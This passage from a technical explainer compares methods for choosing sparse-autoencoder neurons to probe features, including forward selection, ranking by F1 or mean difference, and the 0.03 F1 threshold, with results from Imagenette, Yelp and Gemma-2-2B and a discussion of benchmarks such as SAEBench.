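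The scores also depend heavily on the random seed used in training, even with a single neuron. Zhang and colleagues trained each SAE from ten seeds and report the one with the best F1, so a typical run would score lower than the reported values. They say that the comparison between methods is similar when they average over seeds.

Retraining an SAE can also change which neurons are available to choose from. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different directions. In its simulations, the directions that a Top-K SAE learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones when there were 3,072 of them, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. Two researchers training separate SAEs could therefore get different neurons for the same feature even if both searched exhaustively.

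### Photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues used real data from Imagenette, which has photographs of ten kinds of object, and sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. Separate models had already turned each image into 768 numbers and each sentence into 1,536. The SAEs had up to 128 times as many neurons as inputs, or 98,304 for the photographs. Scoring every pair of those neurons would require checking 4.8 billion intersections, so nobody knows the best sets. Forward selection of 20 neurons requires checking about two million.

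The researchers compared forward selection with four other methods. One was sparse logistic regression, with the penalty tuned until the number of nonzero weights matched the desired number of neurons. The other three were rankings by F1, by recall, and by false-positive rate within a shortlist.

| Type of SAE | Fewest neurons at the best F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ranking by F1 | similar for all, sometimes higher for ranking by F1 |
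| Top-K | sparse regression | usually ranking by F1 |

Forward selection thus had no clear advantage in either type of SAE, despite needing much more computation than the ranking. But the way Zhang and colleagues count neurons may put it at a disadvantage. They use the number of neurons at which a method's F1 peaks, so a method that keeps finding tiny improvements will peak late, even if it was ahead at every smaller size. In its second round, forward selection tries every partner for the best single neuron, including the second-ranked neuron, so with two neurons it can't do worse than the ranking on the data used for selection. Comparing test scores at equal sizes would show whether this early advantage lasts.

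There was also little for a search to improve in 12 of the 15 classes, because the best score from either type of SAE came from a single Top-K neuron. Forward selection and the ranking both start with the neuron that has the highest individual F1, so they pick the same single neuron.

Even the best set for an intersection may use only part of the available information. On Imagenette, the best combinations reached an F1 of 0.897 with Top-K SAEs and 0.752 with ReLU SAEs. A linear support vector machine on the original 768 numbers reached about 0.998, but it was scored on its own training data, so the comparison is uneven. The gap is still far larger than the differences between search methods.

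### When to stop adding neurons

Zhang and colleagues also studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The feature was the first letter of a token, and the data were the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. One of their procedures is forward selection on a shortlist:

1. Find the neurons that are active on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens, and start with the one that is active on the fewest tokens overall.
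2. From the 50 such neurons with the fewest active tokens, add the one that most improves the training F1 of the intersection, provided that the intersection still contains at least 70% of the letter's tokens.
3. Stop when F1 no longer improves, or when the set has ten neurons.

This requires scoring at most 405 intersections per letter. The number of neurons in an intersection has to be limited because each neuron can remove tokens that belong to the letter. When the researchers intersected all the neurons that passed the 70% test, the intersection kept less than 70% of the letter's tokens for 84% of letters in Top-K SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs.

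In a related test, they started with the neuron whose encoder weights best matched a trained probe for the letter. They then intersected it with up to four more neurons, each time choosing the one that raised training F1 the most. The table gives F1 on test tokens, averaged over letters.

| SAE | Active neurons per token | F1, first neuron | F1, with up to four more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, about 4,000 neurons | 40 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
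| Top-K, about 65,000 | 40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Top-K, about 65,000 | 160 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Top-K, about 65,000 | 640 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ReLU, about 65,000 | 187 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The search helped most when 640 neurons were active per token. The first neuron there had a precision of only 0.16, so it had many false positives that an intersection could remove. In the second row, precision was already 0.80, so the low F1 came mainly from missed tokens, which an intersection can't recover.

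Another procedure in the same study combines neurons by union, so the combination counts as active when any of its neurons is active. It starts from the same best-matching neuron and considers the 20 neurons that match the probe most closely. It adds up to ten of them, each only if it raises the union's F1 by more than 0.03.

### Where the 0.03 rule comes from

Chanin and colleagues introduced a threshold of 0.03 in F1 to count how many neurons share a feature, such as the two neurons for "l" and "L". They ranked neurons by their weights in a single probe trained with the Lasso's penalty, then trained new probes on the top one, the top two, and so on up to 15. If adding a neuron raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as another part of the feature. They chose this value after looking at clear cases, where F1 jumped by 0.05 to 0.1. Karvonen and colleagues used the same value in SAEBench,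 a set of standard tests for SAEs, but considered at most ten neurons.

| Procedure | How the neurons combine | Gain required | Most neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | retrained probe | more than 0.03 | 15 |
| SAEBench | retrained probe | more than 0.03 | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, union | any one active | more than 0.03 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, intersection | all active | any gain | 10 |

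The same gain can mean different things in different rows, because a retrained probe can give a poor neuron a small weight, while a union includes all of the neuron's false positives. A neuron that passes the test in a probe may therefore fail it in a union.

The threshold protects against chance gains, but it can also exclude real ones. An average letter in the Gemma data has about 5,200 training tokens, so the standard error of its recall is at most 0.007. A gain of 0.02 could easily be real, but the rule would reject it. If nine more neurons each added 0.02, selection would stop at the first neuron and miss a total gain of 0.18.

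A search that stops at the first small gain can also miss a larger one later. In the three-neuron example with noise variance 0.1, adding A to C raises R² by only 0.002, but adding B next raises it by 0.045. A search that required a gain of 0.03 in R² would stop at C. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this problem by always continuing to 50 neurons, though this made the search longer.

The threshold on F1 gain does suit the study of absorption, which requires separating a feature's main neurons from the rest. Chanin and colleagues found a neuron that is active on most tokens starting with "s" (F1 of 0.81) but not on "short". A separate neuron for the word "short" carries the information about its first letter instead. They call this feature absorption and attribute it to the pressure on SAEs to keep few neurons active. The neuron for "short" adds almost nothing to F1 over all words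 starting with "s", so the threshold keeps it out of the main set. Without a threshold, a search might keep adding neurons for individual words.

### How recent benchmarks choose neurons

Benchmarks that probe SAEs generally choose neurons with a filter. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues rank neurons by mean difference and train a logistic probe on the top one, two or five, for 35 classification tasks. They cite the method's speed and simplicity, and a 2023 comparison by Gurnee and colleagues in which it did about as well as more complex methods. That comparison best supports the choice for a single neuron, the case SAEBench emphasises. But the comparison used ordinary neurons in the Pythia models, and its table didn't include forward selection.

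Kantamneni and colleagues also rank by mean difference, then train a Lasso-penalised probe on the top 16 or 128 SAE neurons. They chose 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and may overfit less, and 128 for better performance. They didn't train on all the neurons because they expected a small number to encode each feature. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* package on PyPI now lets researchers run the same tasks on any SAE in a common format.

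Later studies have kept the simple ranking. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the SAEBench test to evaluate a new type of SAE. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues to eight transcoders, again using mean difference. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses mutual information instead.

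Speed is a strong reason to avoid forward selection when a benchmark covers many SAEs. Sparse probing in SAEBench takes about three minutes per SAE with 16,000 neurons, after a shared set-up of 15 minutes. Using forward selection to choose five neurons for each of the 35 tasks would take about 2.9 million probe fits per SAE, or 48 minutes at a thousand fits per second. For more than 200 SAEs, many of them wider, that would add weeks of computation.

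The drawback is that the benchmark measures the SAE and the selection rule together. If the five neurons with the largest mean differences are near-copies of each other, the probe may score badly even though five others would score well. Karvonen and colleagues report that probing scores fall within a narrow range and distinguish poorly between SAEs. Poor selection that lowers scores by a hundredth or two could therefore change which SAE ranks first, if it lowers some SAEs' scores more than others'.

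The ranking may also favour certain SAE designs. Oozeer and colleagues train SAEs to use neurons that are active on many inputs, and some versions score higher when probed with five neurons. Neurons that are active more often can more easily have large mean differences, so part of this improvement could come from good neurons being easier to find with the ranking.

A neuron can also rank high for the wrong reason. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the top eight neurons for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. They asked a language model to order the eight by relevance and tested the probes on sentences in other languages. A probe on the most relevant neuron alone had an AUC 0.024 higher than a probe on all eight. On a task about logical entailment, using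 only the most relevant neuron raised AUC by 0.052.

Forward selection wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, since a misleading neuron can improve the score on validation data from the same source. It wouldn't help much with absorption either. The neuron for "short" is active on so few words that its mean difference is tiny and it barely improves a probe's F1.

Forward selection should help most when some neurons are near-copies of others, and a benchmark could test this without searching the whole SAE. Choosing five neurons from the 50 with the largest mean differences takes 240 fits per task, or 8,400 fits for all 35 tasks. At a thousand fits per second, that is about eight seconds.
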